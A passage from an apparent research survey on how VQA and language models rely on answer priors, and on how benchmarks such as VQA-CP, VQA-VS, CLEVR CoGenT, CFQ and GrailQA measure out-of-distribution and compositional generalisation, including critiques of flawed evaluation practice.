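Every method raised accuracy on yes/no questions by at least 18 points. On the "other" questions, RUBi left accuracy unchanged, and the question-only opponent lowered BUTD's accuracy by more than ten points. If these methods had taught the models to use the image better in general, we would expect more improvement on questions about colours and objects.

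### Guessing without the image

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found three flaws in how researchers used VQA-CP. The most basic is that, for each question type, the answer frequencies in the test set are nearly the inverse of those in training. If the usual training answer is "no", the usual test answer is "yes". A method can therefore gain accuracy by favouring answers that were rare in training, even if its designers didn't intend this. Many of the methods also rely on the question type, which is the label VQA-CP uses to divide the data.

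The dataset also has no official validation set, so many researchers used the test set to choose a method's settings and to decide when to stop training. An OOD test is supposed to simulate a distribution that nobody knows in advance, which it can't do if methods are tuned on it. Tuning on the test set is a bigger problem here than with a random split, because the best settings for the test are likely to differ greatly from those for the training distribution.

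Researchers also usually measured in-domain accuracy on a second model, which they trained with the same method on VQA v2. Answer frequencies are more even in VQA v2 than in the VQA-CP training set, so a method that inverts those frequencies changes less and does less harm.

To show how much these flaws matter, Teney and colleagues built some deliberately useless methods. For each question type, one method counts how often each answer occurs in training, then guesses at random with probabilities proportional to 1 divided by the count. If "yes" occurs 900 times and "no" 100 times, it answers "no" 90% of the time. Another trains BUTD as usual but always gives its second-ranked answer instead of its top one.

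They also tested a more serious method that pairs each question with a random image ṽ from another question and penalises the model for giving the original answer:

L = Σ L_BCE(f(q, v), a) + λ Σ softmax(f(q, ṽ))[a]

The first sum is the usual loss, a form of cross-entropy that treats each possible answer as a separate yes/no decision. The second adds up the probabilities of the original answers when the image is random. This penalty is meant to stop the model from answering without the right image, but it favors the less common answer rather than just making the model uncertain. Suppose again that 80% of the plates in training are white and the rest are black, and let w be the probability that the model gives "white" for an unrelated image. The average penalty is 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w, which is lowest when w is zero, so the model learns to answer "black" when the image gives it no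 evidence.

The table compares these methods. The in-domain scores come from 8,000 questions that Teney and colleagues held out from the VQA-CP training set, and the last column gives the score after retraining on VQA v2.

| Method | In-domain | OOD, all | OOD, yes/no | OOD, number | OOD, other | VQA v2, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 | 31.98 |
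| Random guesses, inverted | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 27.52 |
| BUTD | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 59.93 |
| BUTD, top answer discarded | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 31.84 |
| BUTD, random images, λ = 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 59.22 |
| BUTD, random images, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 57.24 |

The inverted guesses scored higher on yes/no and number questions than any of the published methods that Teney and colleagues compared. They were almost never right on the other questions, which have too many possible answers. But a simple program can identify the kind of answer a question needs with more than 99% accuracy, so one could use inverted guesses for yes/no and number questions and ordinary BUTD for the rest. By a calculation from the table, this combination would score about 56% overall, slightly more than the best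 method listed there, without using the image for nearly half of the questions.

With λ at 12, the random-image penalty raised OOD accuracy by 16.6 points but lowered in-domain accuracy by 10.5. The usual check, retraining on VQA v2, would have hidden most of that loss because it showed a drop of only 2.7 points. Almost all of the OOD gain came from yes/no and number questions, and accuracy on the other questions rose by just 0.25 points.

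A milder penalty may have produced some real improvement. Teney and colleagues trained and tested the model only on the "other" questions and varied λ. At λ = 4, OOD accuracy rose from 45.96% to 47.95%, while in-domain accuracy fell from 59.14% to 56.89%. They see an OOD gain with only a small in-domain loss as a sign of better generalisation. But this gain was slightly smaller than the loss, and they chose the best result on the test set, as is common practice.

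There is stronger evidence of real improvement for gradient supervision, an earlier method by three of the same researchers. It trains a model on pairs of examples that differ only slightly but have different answers. On the "other" questions, it improved in-domain accuracy from 54.74% to 56.10% and OOD accuracy from 43.33% to 44.70%. A model that had only learned to favour rare answers should have lost in-domain accuracy, although gains this small could also be due to chance. Another of their methods, unshuffling, gained 4.73 points on the OOD test and lost only 0.76 in-domain, but it works best on VQA-CP when it has access to the question types.

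### Does it help to direct the model to the right part of the image?

HINT and SCR use human annotations of which parts of an image matter for a question. They measure how sensitive an answer's probability is to each region of the image, then train the model so that the regions people consider important have the most influence on the correct answer. This seems more likely to improve understanding than penalizing common answers.

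Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this explanation by giving the methods the wrong regions. With the human annotations, HINT raised BUTD's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 40.1% to 48.2%, and SCR raised it to 49.1%. When they reversed the importance scores, so that the model learned to rely on irrelevant regions, accuracy was 48.0% with HINT and 49.2% with SCR. Random regions worked equally well, even when they changed with every pass through the training data.

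The different versions also got mostly the same questions right, agreeing on about nine in ten. In all of them, accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by making the model forget the common training answers. To check this, they replaced the annotations with a penalty that pushes the score of every answer toward zero, including the correct one:

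L = BCE(P, a) + λ BCE(P, 0)

BCE is the same kind of loss as L_BCE above, P contains the scores of all possible answers, and a contains the correct ones. With λ set to 1 and the penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model scored 48.9% on VQA-CP v2. This is almost the same score as HINT and SCR, although the penalty contains no information about the image.

Even with the right annotations, few correct answers depended on the right part of the image. Shrestha and colleagues counted an answer as properly grounded if the region that influenced it most was among the three most relevant. That was true of 29.76% of the correct answers with HINT and 19.78% with SCR. These percentages were higher with the right annotations than with the wrong ones, so the right annotations had some effect on which regions influenced the model's answers, but not on its accuracy.

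The annotations may have helped in another way. Teney and colleagues noticed that the annotations cover only some of the training questions, and that the answers to these questions are distributed more like those in the test. A model trained on this subset would learn something about the test frequencies, whichever regions it learned to use. This can't be the whole explanation, since the penalty on all answers works without any annotations.

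In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that such experiments don't test these methods fairly. The models use features that another network has extracted from the image, and these often lack the information needed for the answer. Directing a model to the plate doesn't help if the features don't include the plate's colour. Reich and Schultz found that the methods can be much more effective when the features contain the relevant information. This doesn't change the explanation for the earlier gains on VQA-CP, but it suggests that the approach failed partly because of poor image features.

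### Rules for a sound test

Teney and colleagues still consider VQA-CP useful, provided that researchers change how they use it. Their criticisms and recommendations amount to five rules:

1. Test the same trained model on in-domain and OOD questions. For VQA-CP, this means holding out 8,000 random training questions.
2. Don't use the OOD test set to choose settings or to decide when to stop training.
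3. Concentrate on the "other" questions, which are hard to get right by guessing.
4. Find out where a gain comes from. Tune the baselines as carefully as the new method, check that a stronger version of the method has a larger effect, and average small differences over several runs.
5. In new benchmarks, include several kinds and degrees of shift, as well as pairs of examples in which a small change alters the answer.

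MUTANT does fairly well by these rules. Gokhale and colleagues trained a version based on LXMERT on VQA-CP and tested it on the official VQA v2 test set without retraining. It scored 67.63%, compared with 70.24% on the VQA v2 validation set for a version trained on VQA v2. A model that had only inverted the training frequencies would have done much worse on a test with more evenly distributed answers. On VQA-CP itself, MUTANT scored 69.52%, 23.29 points above LXMERT without the method.

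Without the additional losses, MUTANT's altered examples improved BUTD by 10.42 points and LXMERT by 13.46. Part of this gain probably comes from changing the answer frequencies in training. For example, removing every dog from a photograph changes the answer to "Is there a dog?" from "yes" to "no", which may return to training a pairing of question type and answer that VQA-CP had kept for the test. This is a legitimate way to improve a model, but it makes the test a weaker measure of how well the model handles unfamiliar answer frequencies. Adding Learned-Mixin +H to MUTANT lowered the score, possibly because it also suppressed useful associations, such as the one between "what sport" and the names of sports.

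With QIRL, Xu and colleagues continued the old practice of reporting results on the VQA-CP test set and, after retraining, on VQA v2. Their scores of 88.91% on yes/no questions and 51.60% on number questions are only slightly above those of the inverted guesses. The gain of 5.39 points on the other questions is harder to dismiss, but without an in-domain score for the same model, we can't tell how much the method reduced in-domain accuracy.

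They also added a module that declines to answer if the image doesn't seem to match the question, and a score that counts every refusal as correct. By that measure, overall accuracy rose from 61.73% to 65.03%. But a model that always declined would score 100%, even on questions whose answers are visible in the image.

### Nine shortcuts instead of one

A model that no longer relies on the question type may still rely on another shortcut, such as answering "tennis" whenever the image contains a racket. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced the VQA-VS benchmark to test for nine such shortcuts. Four depend on the question, two on the objects in the image, and three on both.

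They divided the VQA v2 data at random into training, validation and in-domain test sets. From the in-domain test set, they then selected nine overlapping OOD test sets, one for each shortcut. To find the word w in a question that is most closely tied to the answer a, they calculated

MI(w, a) = log [f(w, a) / (f(w) × f(a) / K)]

where f counts the examples that contain the word, the answer or both, and K is the total number of examples. If "banana" occurs in 100 of 10,000 examples, and "yellow" is the answer in 200, one would expect them to occur together twice by chance. If they actually occur together 60 times, the score is log 30. For the shortcut based on single words, Si and colleagues then grouped the questions by their highest-scoring word and selected the rare answers within each group, by the same rule as in GQA-OOD.

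This design prevents most of the tricks that work on VQA-CP. The training data keep their natural frequencies, the in-domain and OOD scores come from the same model, and researchers can choose settings on the in-domain validation set. The table compares the mean over the nine OOD tests with the score on VQA-CP v2, where the models were trained separately and Si and colleagues had to use the test set for selection. SSL and LPF also counter priors. SSL adds a training task to balance the data, and LPF gives less weight to examples that the model could answer from the prior.

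| Model | VQA-VS, in-domain | VQA-VS, OOD mean | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MRL | 62.03 | 42.65 | 37.23 |
| S-MRL with RUBi | 59.09 | 38.73 | 48.08 |
| BUTD | 65.20 | 46.80 | 41.57 |
| BUTD with Learned-Mixin +H | 56.89 | 45.85 | 52.01 |
| BUTD with LPF (strong setting) | 54.72 | 43.31 | 55.67 |
| BUTD with SSL | 64.81 | 45.62 | 57.59 |
| LXMERT | 72.21 | 53.70 | 47.19 |

All four methods raised the score on VQA-CP by at least ten points but lowered the OOD mean on VQA-VS. Learned-Mixin +H gained 0.9 points on the test for the question-type shortcut, which it was designed to counter, but lost accuracy on most of the other tests. A weaker setting of LPF gained less on VQA-CP and lost less on VQA-VS, so the same property of the method seems to cause both the gain and the loss.

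The choice of validation data also affected the result for SSL. It scored 0.24 points above plain BUTD when Si and colleagues selected models on the OOD test sets, but 1.18 points below when they used the in-domain validation set.

LXMERT, which has no method for countering priors, did better than every other model on all nine OOD tests. Its advantage is pretraining on a large collection of images and text. If a model recognises more in an image, it has stronger evidence to weigh against the prior, as Bayes' rule would suggest. But LXMERT's mean OOD score was still 18.5 points below its in-domain score, about the same drop as BUTD's.

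Si and colleagues also varied the share of training examples with common answers while keeping the total the same. As this share grew, accuracy on rare answers fell substantially. Accuracy on common answers rose quickly at first but changed little once the share reached about 30%. More balanced training data may therefore help with rare answers with little loss of accuracy on common ones.

VQA-VS can't completely separate the shortcuts, because question types and the objects in the image often occur together. Like GQA-OOD, it tests a milder shift than VQA-CP does. The methods may still help when answer frequencies at test time are nearly the inverse of those in training, but developers would have to know that in advance.

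### Training large vision-language models to use the image

For models that write free text, Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, measured how training changes the probability of the target response with and without the image. They examined the instruction-tuning stage of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, in which it learns to respond to requests about images. The log-probability of the target response rose by nearly the same amount in both cases. Chen and Li define the rise without the image as language bias:

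B = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the instruction, y is the response, π is the model during training, and π_ref is the model before this stage. Their first method, language-bias regularisation, adds the size of B to the usual loss:

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, v, y₍<t₎) + α |B|

The sum runs over the words of the response. The model predicts each word from the instruction, the image v and the preceding words. The added term discourages the model from getting better at predicting the response without the image.

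But such an improvement can be legitimate. The model has to learn how long a response should be and how to phrase it, and many words in a long description can be predicted from the words before them. Even an ideal model would learn which answers are common. B therefore measures useful learning as well as bias, which may be why α has to be very small (0.00001 in the main experiments).

The regularised version of LLaVA-1.5 7B improved on most general tests, but usually only slightly. It gained 0.7 points on GQA and 3.9 on VizWiz, the dataset of photographs taken by visually impaired people, but lost 0.5 on RealWorldQA. It also made only modest gains on standard tests for hallucination, in which a model describes things that aren't in the image.

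A second method applies to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. It penalises the model if responses become more probable without the image:

L_penalty = −log σ(β log [π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x)])

The function σ is the same as in RUBi, and β sets how sharply the penalty responds to changes in probability. On one hallucination test, MMHal-Bench, 54% of responses contained hallucinations after preference training without the penalty, compared with 43% after the same training with it. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 46% to 42%. People who evaluated descriptions of 100 photographs found fewer errors of several kinds with both of Chen and Li's methods.

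These methods don't require knowing the test frequencies, and Chen and Li used the same settings for models of different sizes. Comparing the same training with and without the penalty also isolates the penalty's effect. But the tests don't change how often each answer is correct, so they can't show whether a model would handle such a change better. The results are evidence that the descriptions became somewhat more accurate.

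Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, tried to measure reliance on text by changing the question while keeping the image the same. They took 540 images with questions from 21 existing datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. It wrote three from the original question or from simpler questions about details of the image, and the fourth from the image alone. All 11 models did worst on the fourth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 64.6% on the original questions to 31.6%, and Qwen3.5-9B from 69.3% to 42.0%.

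Singla and colleagues then withheld the images from six open models. Accuracy fell to 1–9%, even on the original questions, which the models had answered correctly 40–69% of the time with the images. This shows that the questions require the images, but it also weakens the claim that the models had been guessing from the text, since they were rarely right with the text alone.

Scores may be lower on the new questions simply because they are harder. Another language model rated the original questions about 2.5 out of 5 for difficulty, and those written from the image alone 4.07. Human reviewers also had to correct 42.8% of Gemini's answers to the questions written from the image alone. Unlike CounterCount and VTK-Bench, the benchmark doesn't record whether a wrong answer was the usual one, so we can't tell whether a model relied on a prior or misread the image.

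Singla and colleagues also used the new questions for reinforcement learning with GRPO. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those with an above-average reward more likely. They trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on each kind of question and rewarded correct answers in the right format. The reward doesn't check whether the model used the image, but the no-image test suggests that the model would rarely answer correctly without it.

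On 100 held-out questions of each kind, accuracy rose by 17 to 27 points, for example from 21.5% to 39.3% on the questions written from the image alone. Singla and colleagues caution that some of this gain may come from better formatting. They consider the results of a second test stronger evidence. It used 200 questions from sources that weren't in the training data, and the untrained model scored 40.9%, while the four trained versions scored between 48.6% and 58.4%.

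The second test uses new data, as required, and improving on both tests is a better sign than the trade-offs on VQA-CP. But formatting could still explain the gains, because a model that has learned to finish its answers in the right format will also do so on questions from new sources. The test also covers only one small model and doesn't systematically change the answer frequencies. Testing the trained model on pairs of ordinary and altered images, such as those in CounterCount, would show more directly whether it had become less likely to give the usual answer when the image contradicts that answer.

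## Do new combinations cause errors that answer frequencies do not explain?

Some models fail on new combinations even when every answer is as common in the test as in training. But many tests of composition also change the answer frequencies at some level, and that change can account for most of the lost accuracy.

### How a held-out pair changes the answer frequencies

In the plates and stop lights example, training has only green plates and red stop lights, and the test has only red plates and green stop lights. The overall answer prior stays the same, but P(green | plate) falls from 1 to 0. Whenever the answer is one half of a held-out pair, the answer frequencies given the other half have to change between training and test.

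A model may then call a red plate green for two reasons. It may detect the red but give it too little weight, because every plate in training was green. Or it may fail to recognise red on a plate, because it learned what red looks like only from stop lights. In Bayes' rule, with the object o in place of the question type, the first error comes from the prior P(a | o) and the second from the evidence P(v | a, o). The training data has no red plates, so a model has to estimate both terms from other objects.

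A question about something other than the held-out pair, such as whether the red plate is empty, can separate the two causes. The combination of colour and object is still new, but "yes" and "no" can be equally common in both sets.

### Two divisions of the same questions

C-VQA and VQA-CP v1 contain the same questions and photographs, since both re-divide the training and validation sets of VQA v1. C-VQA puts questions that share content words and an answer in the same set. VQA-CP instead groups questions that share a question type and an answer, so the common answers in training become uncommon in testing. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the ordinary split, C-VQA and VQA-CP v1, in that order.

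| Model | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCB | 60.97 → 54.15 → 34.39 | 81.62 → 71.33 → 37.96 | 34.56 → 24.90 → 11.80 | 52.16 → 47.84 → 39.90 |
| SAN | 55.86 → 45.25 → 26.88 | 78.54 → 66.96 → 35.34 | 33.46 → 24.30 → 11.34 | 44.51 → 33.19 → 24.70 |
| NMN | 54.83 → 49.05 → 29.64 | 80.39 → 72.96 → 38.85 | 33.45 → 31.02 → 11.23 | 41.07 → 34.49 → 27.88 |

MCB lost 6.8 points on C-VQA and 26.6 on VQA-CP. SAN lost 10.6 and 29.0, and NMN lost 5.8 and 25.2. This suggests that new combinations cause much smaller losses than reversed answer frequencies. The difference was smaller on the "other" questions, where the loss on C-VQA was 35% to 57% of the loss on VQA-CP.

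The comparison would be cleaner if C-VQA left answer frequencies unchanged, but Agrawal and colleagues contradict themselves about whether it does. In the C-VQA paper, they wrote that the answer distributions for a question type differ significantly between training and test. When the same four researchers introduced VQA-CP, they wrote that these distributions don't change much in C-VQA.

The errors on C-VQA support the first description. MCB's largest drop, 30.8 points, was on questions that begin with "is it", such as "Is it daytime?", where the correct answer was "no" in training and "yes" in the test. SAN's largest drop, 40.7 points, was on questions such as "What room is this?". One correct answer in the test is "living room", which was never correct for this wording in training, and the models tended to give familiar answers such as "kitchen". Yet "living room" did appear in training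 as an answer to "Which room is this?", which means the same thing. The models had therefore tied their answers to the wording, so these errors are weak evidence about their ability to combine ideas.

C-VQA's split makes such reversals unavoidable. In its test set, 37.76% of the question strings also occur in training, always with a different answer, because the two sets share no question-answer pairs. A model that memorised the training answer to each question would get nearly all of these repeated questions wrong. Answer frequencies therefore explain some of the losses on C-VQA. Conversely, VQA-CP doesn't test answer frequencies alone, because it also holds out pairings of question types and answers.

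### Familiar shapes in new colours

*CLEVR* (2016) comes closer to separating the two causes. It is a dataset of computer-generated scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres, with computer-generated questions about them. One part, later known as CoGenT, has two versions. In condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In condition B, the cubes and cylinders swap colours. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both conditions.

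The researchers trained models on condition A and tested them on both conditions. The best one, a network with spatial attention, named the colour of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time in condition A and 51% in condition B. Its accuracy on the colour of spheres stayed about the same, so it could recognise all eight colours. Cubes and cylinders each have entirely different colours in the two conditions, so a model that gave only the colours it had learned for each shape would have scored zero on them in condition B. The network's score of 51% therefore means that it did not always answer with those colours.

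On questions about whether a cube or cylinder was metal or rubber, the network's accuracy fell only from 90% to 81%. These objects have the same new combinations of shape and colour, but swapping the colours shouldn't affect how often "metal" is correct. The new combinations therefore lowered accuracy by 9 points when the answer frequencies stayed the same and by 34 points when they reversed. The other models' accuracy did not fall on questions about material.

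Still, the other 25 points may not all come from the answer prior, because the question about material may understate the effect of the new combination. A model can tell metal from rubber without identifying the object's colour, but to answer a question about colour, it must recognise red on a cube for the first time.

Later models did better on CoGenT but still lost accuracy in condition B. The model in *Transparency by Design* (2018) scored 98.8% on all questions in condition A and 75.4% in condition B. After further training on 30,000 questions from condition B, it scored 96.9% in A and 96.3% in B. That quick recovery fits both explanations, because the new examples supplied the missing combinations and also corrected the colour frequencies. According to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), later methods have reduced these failures without eliminating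 them.

### Keeping the parts equally common

A test of composition should change how parts combine while keeping the frequency of each part the same. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced two measurements based on this idea. Its dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), is named after the database Freebase and contains 239,357 questions about films, people and companies. The questions were generated from 443 rules, and the dataset records which rules produced each one. Each rule is an "atom", and each way of applying several rules together is a "compound". For example, training might include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", while the test might include "Who produced Inception?".

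To compare training and test, they use the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of atom or compound k in training, and qₖ is its share in the test. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The atom divergence D_A and compound divergence D_C are then

D_A = 1 − C₀.₅ (computed over atoms)

D_C = 1 − C₀.₁ (computed over compounds)

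If objects and colours are the atoms in the example of the plates and stop lights, D_A is 0 because each object and each colour is equally common in both sets. D_C is 1 because no object-colour pair occurs in both.

Because the exponent is 0.1, the sum depends more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often. Suppose a compound makes up half of the test. It adds 0.50 to the sum if it also makes up half of training, 0.34 if it makes up only 1%, and nothing if it is absent. With an exponent of 0.5, the compound would add only 0.07 if it made up 1% of training.

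Keysers and colleagues built their splits by adding one question at a time to the training or test set, each time choosing the question that kept the two divergences closest to their targets. Their three maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits have a D_C of about 0.7 and a D_A of 0.02. Older ways of holding out combinations gave a much lower D_C. For instance, keeping whole question patterns out of training gave a D_C of 0.005.

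Answer frequencies have little influence in this test because the model translates each question into a formal database query, with placeholders instead of names, rather than answering it. For yes/no questions, Keysers and colleagues also chose at random whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no", so a question's structure gives no clue to the answer.

Three kinds of network scored 97.4–98.5% on a random split but only 14.9–18.9% on the MCD splits, with about 96,000 training questions in each case. Atom frequencies hardly changed, so they can't explain a loss of around 80 points. Across splits with different amounts of compound divergence, that divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy (R²).

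The test questions in the MCD splits are also longer than the training questions, but differences in length accounted for only 11–22% of the variation. Length may still have contributed to the most common error, leaving out part of the query. For example, on a question about which film producer's spouse had both executive produced and edited three films, the best network left out "executive produced".

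### Where large language models stand

Pretrained models do far better on CFQ. In Fu and Liu (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 81.1% on the three MCD splits, and prompting methods that break questions into parts can do better still. CFQ has been public for years, so some of it may be in the pretraining text. Pretraining helped much less with SCAN, the set of commands such as "jump twice". When the test commands required longer sequences of actions than the training commands, the same model scored 11.9%.

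Fu and Liu also found that when a fine-tuned model failed on a new combination in these tests, it often produced a structure that was common in training. Reinforcement learning raised Llama's average on CFQ from 81.1% to 83.9%, mainly by making the model's first attempt correct more often. With many attempts, models with and without reinforcement learning did about equally well. For some questions, then, the model could already produce the right query but was more likely to produce a familiar one, much as a vision-language model may be able to count a dog's legs but still give the usual number. The small gain suggests that such cases explain only a few of the errors.

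People paraphrased the questions in GrailQA, the dataset *Beyond I.I.D.* uses for its three levels of generalisation, so their wording varies more. In the validation and test sets, a quarter of the questions come from the training distribution, a quarter require new combinations of familiar relations, classes and functions, and half come from subject areas that are missing from training. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between a model's set of answers and the correct set. The first two rows are Gu and colleagues' original results on the test set. The other rows are results on the validation set from *GAPD* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026).

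| Model | Training distribution | New combination | New subject area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking model with GloVe | 67.3 | 47.8 | 33.8 |
| Ranking model with BERT | 67.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| TIARA | 91.2 | 74.8 | 80.7 |
| KBQA-R1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 91.5 | 82.5 | 85.2 |
| GAPD (Llama-3.1-8B) | 93.8 | 87.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, prompted | 64.3 | 65.6 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 68.6 | 68.8 | 81.9 |

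GloVe represents each word by a fixed list of numbers, while BERT takes the surrounding words into account. Replacing GloVe with BERT helped with new combinations and helped most with new subject areas. It made no difference on questions from the training distribution, so an ordinary test would not have shown the benefit.

Gu and colleagues also tested a model that writes the query piece by piece instead of ranking complete candidates. Its score fell from 53.9 on the training distribution to 36.0 on new combinations, a larger drop than that of the ranking model with BERT. They suggest that the ranking model does better because its candidates come from facts near the entity in the question, so they include fewer of the familiar queries that might mislead it.

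The gap between ordinary questions and new combinations was 13.1 points for the original ranking model and 6.8 for GAPD. Some of that gap could exist because the new combinations are harder questions. The two prompted models help check this because they were not fine-tuned on GrailQA, so whether a combination appeared in its training set should have little effect on their scores. They did about equally well on both kinds of question, but Sun and colleagues tested them on only 200 questions, perhaps 50 of them new combinations, so a real difference of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed.

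GrailQA only requires each part to occur in training. Unlike CFQ, it does not keep each part's frequency constant, so some of the remaining gap may come from parts that are rarer in training.

*CompoST* tests how far a model can generalize beyond the combinations it has learned. A program generates questions from small networks of facts in the DBpedia database. For example, one question asks for the spouse of Marian Shields Robinson's child, and another asks who is both Michelle Obama's spouse and Malia Obama's parent. Together they contain all the parts of a third question, which asks who is married to Robinson's child and is also Malia Obama's parent.

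The dataset has three difficulty levels. Models train on pieces containing up to 75% of the relations in a full network at the easy level, 50% at the medium level and 25% at the hard level. The best fine-tuned model, GPT-4o-mini, reached F1 scores of 0.45, 0.26 and 0.09 at these levels on the test questions, where 1 is perfect, but at least 0.92 on its training questions. Training and test questions also differ more in size at the harder levels, so the decline isn't due to new combinations alone.

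In another version, the prompt contained up to ten solved questions that together covered every relation in the new one. The best scores then varied little with difficulty (0.57, 0.55 and 0.51), which suggests that much of the earlier decline came from failing to recall the right relations. But even with every relation in the prompt, the models missed about half of the possible score. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

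### New combinations compared with new entities

Questions that people type into a search engine are harder to divide into parts, but they show how retrieval affects the results. Liu and colleagues sorted test questions from Natural Questions and two other datasets into three groups and had annotators check the grouping. Questions in the first group reword a training question. Those in the second combine familiar parts in a new way. One example is "when is the next scandal episode coming out", because the training data contains the same question about another series. Questions in the third group name an entity that no training question mentions. The table shows the percentage of test questions from Natural Questions that each model answered correctly.

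| Model | Type | Repeated question | New combination | New entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | open-book | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| RAG | open-book | 75.8 | 30.4 | 37.7 |
| DPR | open-book | 71.3 | 25.9 | 33.8 |
| T5-11B | closed-book | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART | closed-book | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

The closed-book models did worse with new entities, presumably because they had stored too little about them. The open-book models did worse with new combinations, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a difficulty with composition. Their results also suggest other causes.

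The first is retrieval. The retriever's first 100 passages included the correct answer for 92.0% of the repeated questions, 82.4% of the new combinations and 83.1% of the questions with new entities. FiD reads 100 passages, so missing answers could explain about 10 of the 39 points it lost between repeated questions and new combinations. They can't explain why it did worse on new combinations than on new entities, because retrieval was almost equally good for both. However, a passage may contain the answer without the details that show which question it answers. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happens more often for new combinations.

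Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a question with a new entity is usually a new combination too. If the combination were the main obstacle, FiD should have done no better on these questions than on new combinations of familiar parts. To test whether new entities themselves cause errors, they took 100 such questions and replaced the entity, in both the question and the passages, with one from the training questions. FiD gave the same answer 73% of the time, and faulty replacements caused some of the changes, so the unfamiliar name itself made little difference.

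Familiar entities can make a question harder. Among the new combinations for which the retriever had found the answer, accuracy was lower when the entity was more common in the training questions. The most common entities were mostly countries, and Wikipedia has many similar facts about them. When asked how many farmers there are in the USA, the model answered "2.2 million", which is the number of farms, instead of "3.2 million". Some of these questions are also ambiguous, such as when the answer depends on the year. These problems help explain why the model scored lower on new combinations than on new entities, and they have little to do with composition.

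FiD also did better on questions whose patterns were common in training. Liu and colleagues got these patterns by replacing the names in each question, as in "who plays [entity] in [entity]". But common patterns made up a similar share of all three groups, so pattern frequency can't explain why FiD did better on repeated questions.

The evidence that the models fall back on common answers is weaker. T5-11B gave an answer that also occurs in the training data for 63.2% of the new combinations and 53.3% of the questions with new entities. Some of this overlap is expected, since a calculation from Lewis and colleagues' figures shows that the correct answers to nearly half of the new questions also occur there. The rest of the new questions have unseen answers, so these results can't separate the two problems.

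The difference between the two types of model doesn't hold on every dataset either. On TriviaQA, RAG did about equally well on new combinations and new entities (47.6% and 47.8%). On WebQuestions, it did slightly better on new combinations, probably because that dataset has so few training questions that even well-known entities count as new.

### New sequences with familiar results

A model can also pass a test of new combinations without combining anything. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, using small networks that had to apply a sequence of functions to a string of six letters. One function sorts the letters, and another returns the most frequent letter. Sorting a string doesn't change which letter is most frequent, so the two functions give the same result in either order. If training includes one order, a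 model can answer the other correctly by reusing what it learned.

They called such sequences equivalent and varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. For networks trained to give only the final result, accuracy rose from 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent to 70–80% when all did.

The 4% figure depends on a strict definition, under which two sequences are equivalent if their results match for at least 1% of strings. With a threshold of 95%, accuracy was still 84% on a split that supposedly had no equivalents, because many test sequences had a near-equivalent in training. A benchmark that only checks whether a sequence is new may therefore greatly overestimate a model's ability to compose.

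In another experiment, each of six functions replaced every letter with a different one according to a random table. The tables were one-to-one, and Pruthi and colleagues found no two sequences of functions that gave the same results. Networks trained to give only the final result got none of the new sequences right, even when these had only two functions. They had little trouble with new strings when the sequence was familiar.

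Answer frequencies can't explain this failure. The input letters are random, and a one-to-one table keeps them random, so the answer prior is uniform for every sequence of functions, in both training and testing, and gives a model no help. The networks failed because they hadn't learned to apply two familiar functions in a new order without writing anything down. Networks of the same size that learned to write out the result after each function scored almost perfectly.

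These networks are tiny, but equivalent training examples also help larger models. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the output of programs from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Accuracy rose substantially if the fine-tuning data included other programs for the same task, and only slightly if it didn't. But real programs for the same task can share more than their results, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments with letters.

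Pruthi and colleagues separately varied what they call module coverage, which is how often each function occurs in each position. They measured the change between training and test as

D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ D_KL(P′(Tⱼ) ‖ P(Tⱼ))

Here k is the number of functions in the sequence, P(Tⱼ) is the distribution of the function in position j in training, and P′(Tⱼ) is its distribution in the test. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL is the sum of P′ log(P′/P) over all functions. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if a function occurs in the test in a position where it never occurred in training.

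As this divergence grew, accuracy fell steadily, even in the networks that wrote out each step. A function can be equally common in the training and test sets and still cause errors because it comes last in training but first in testing. In Hadley's terms, the test then moves from weak toward strong systematicity. CFQ's atom divergence measures how often a rule occurs but not where, so some of the lost accuracy on CFQ may also come from parts in unfamiliar positions.

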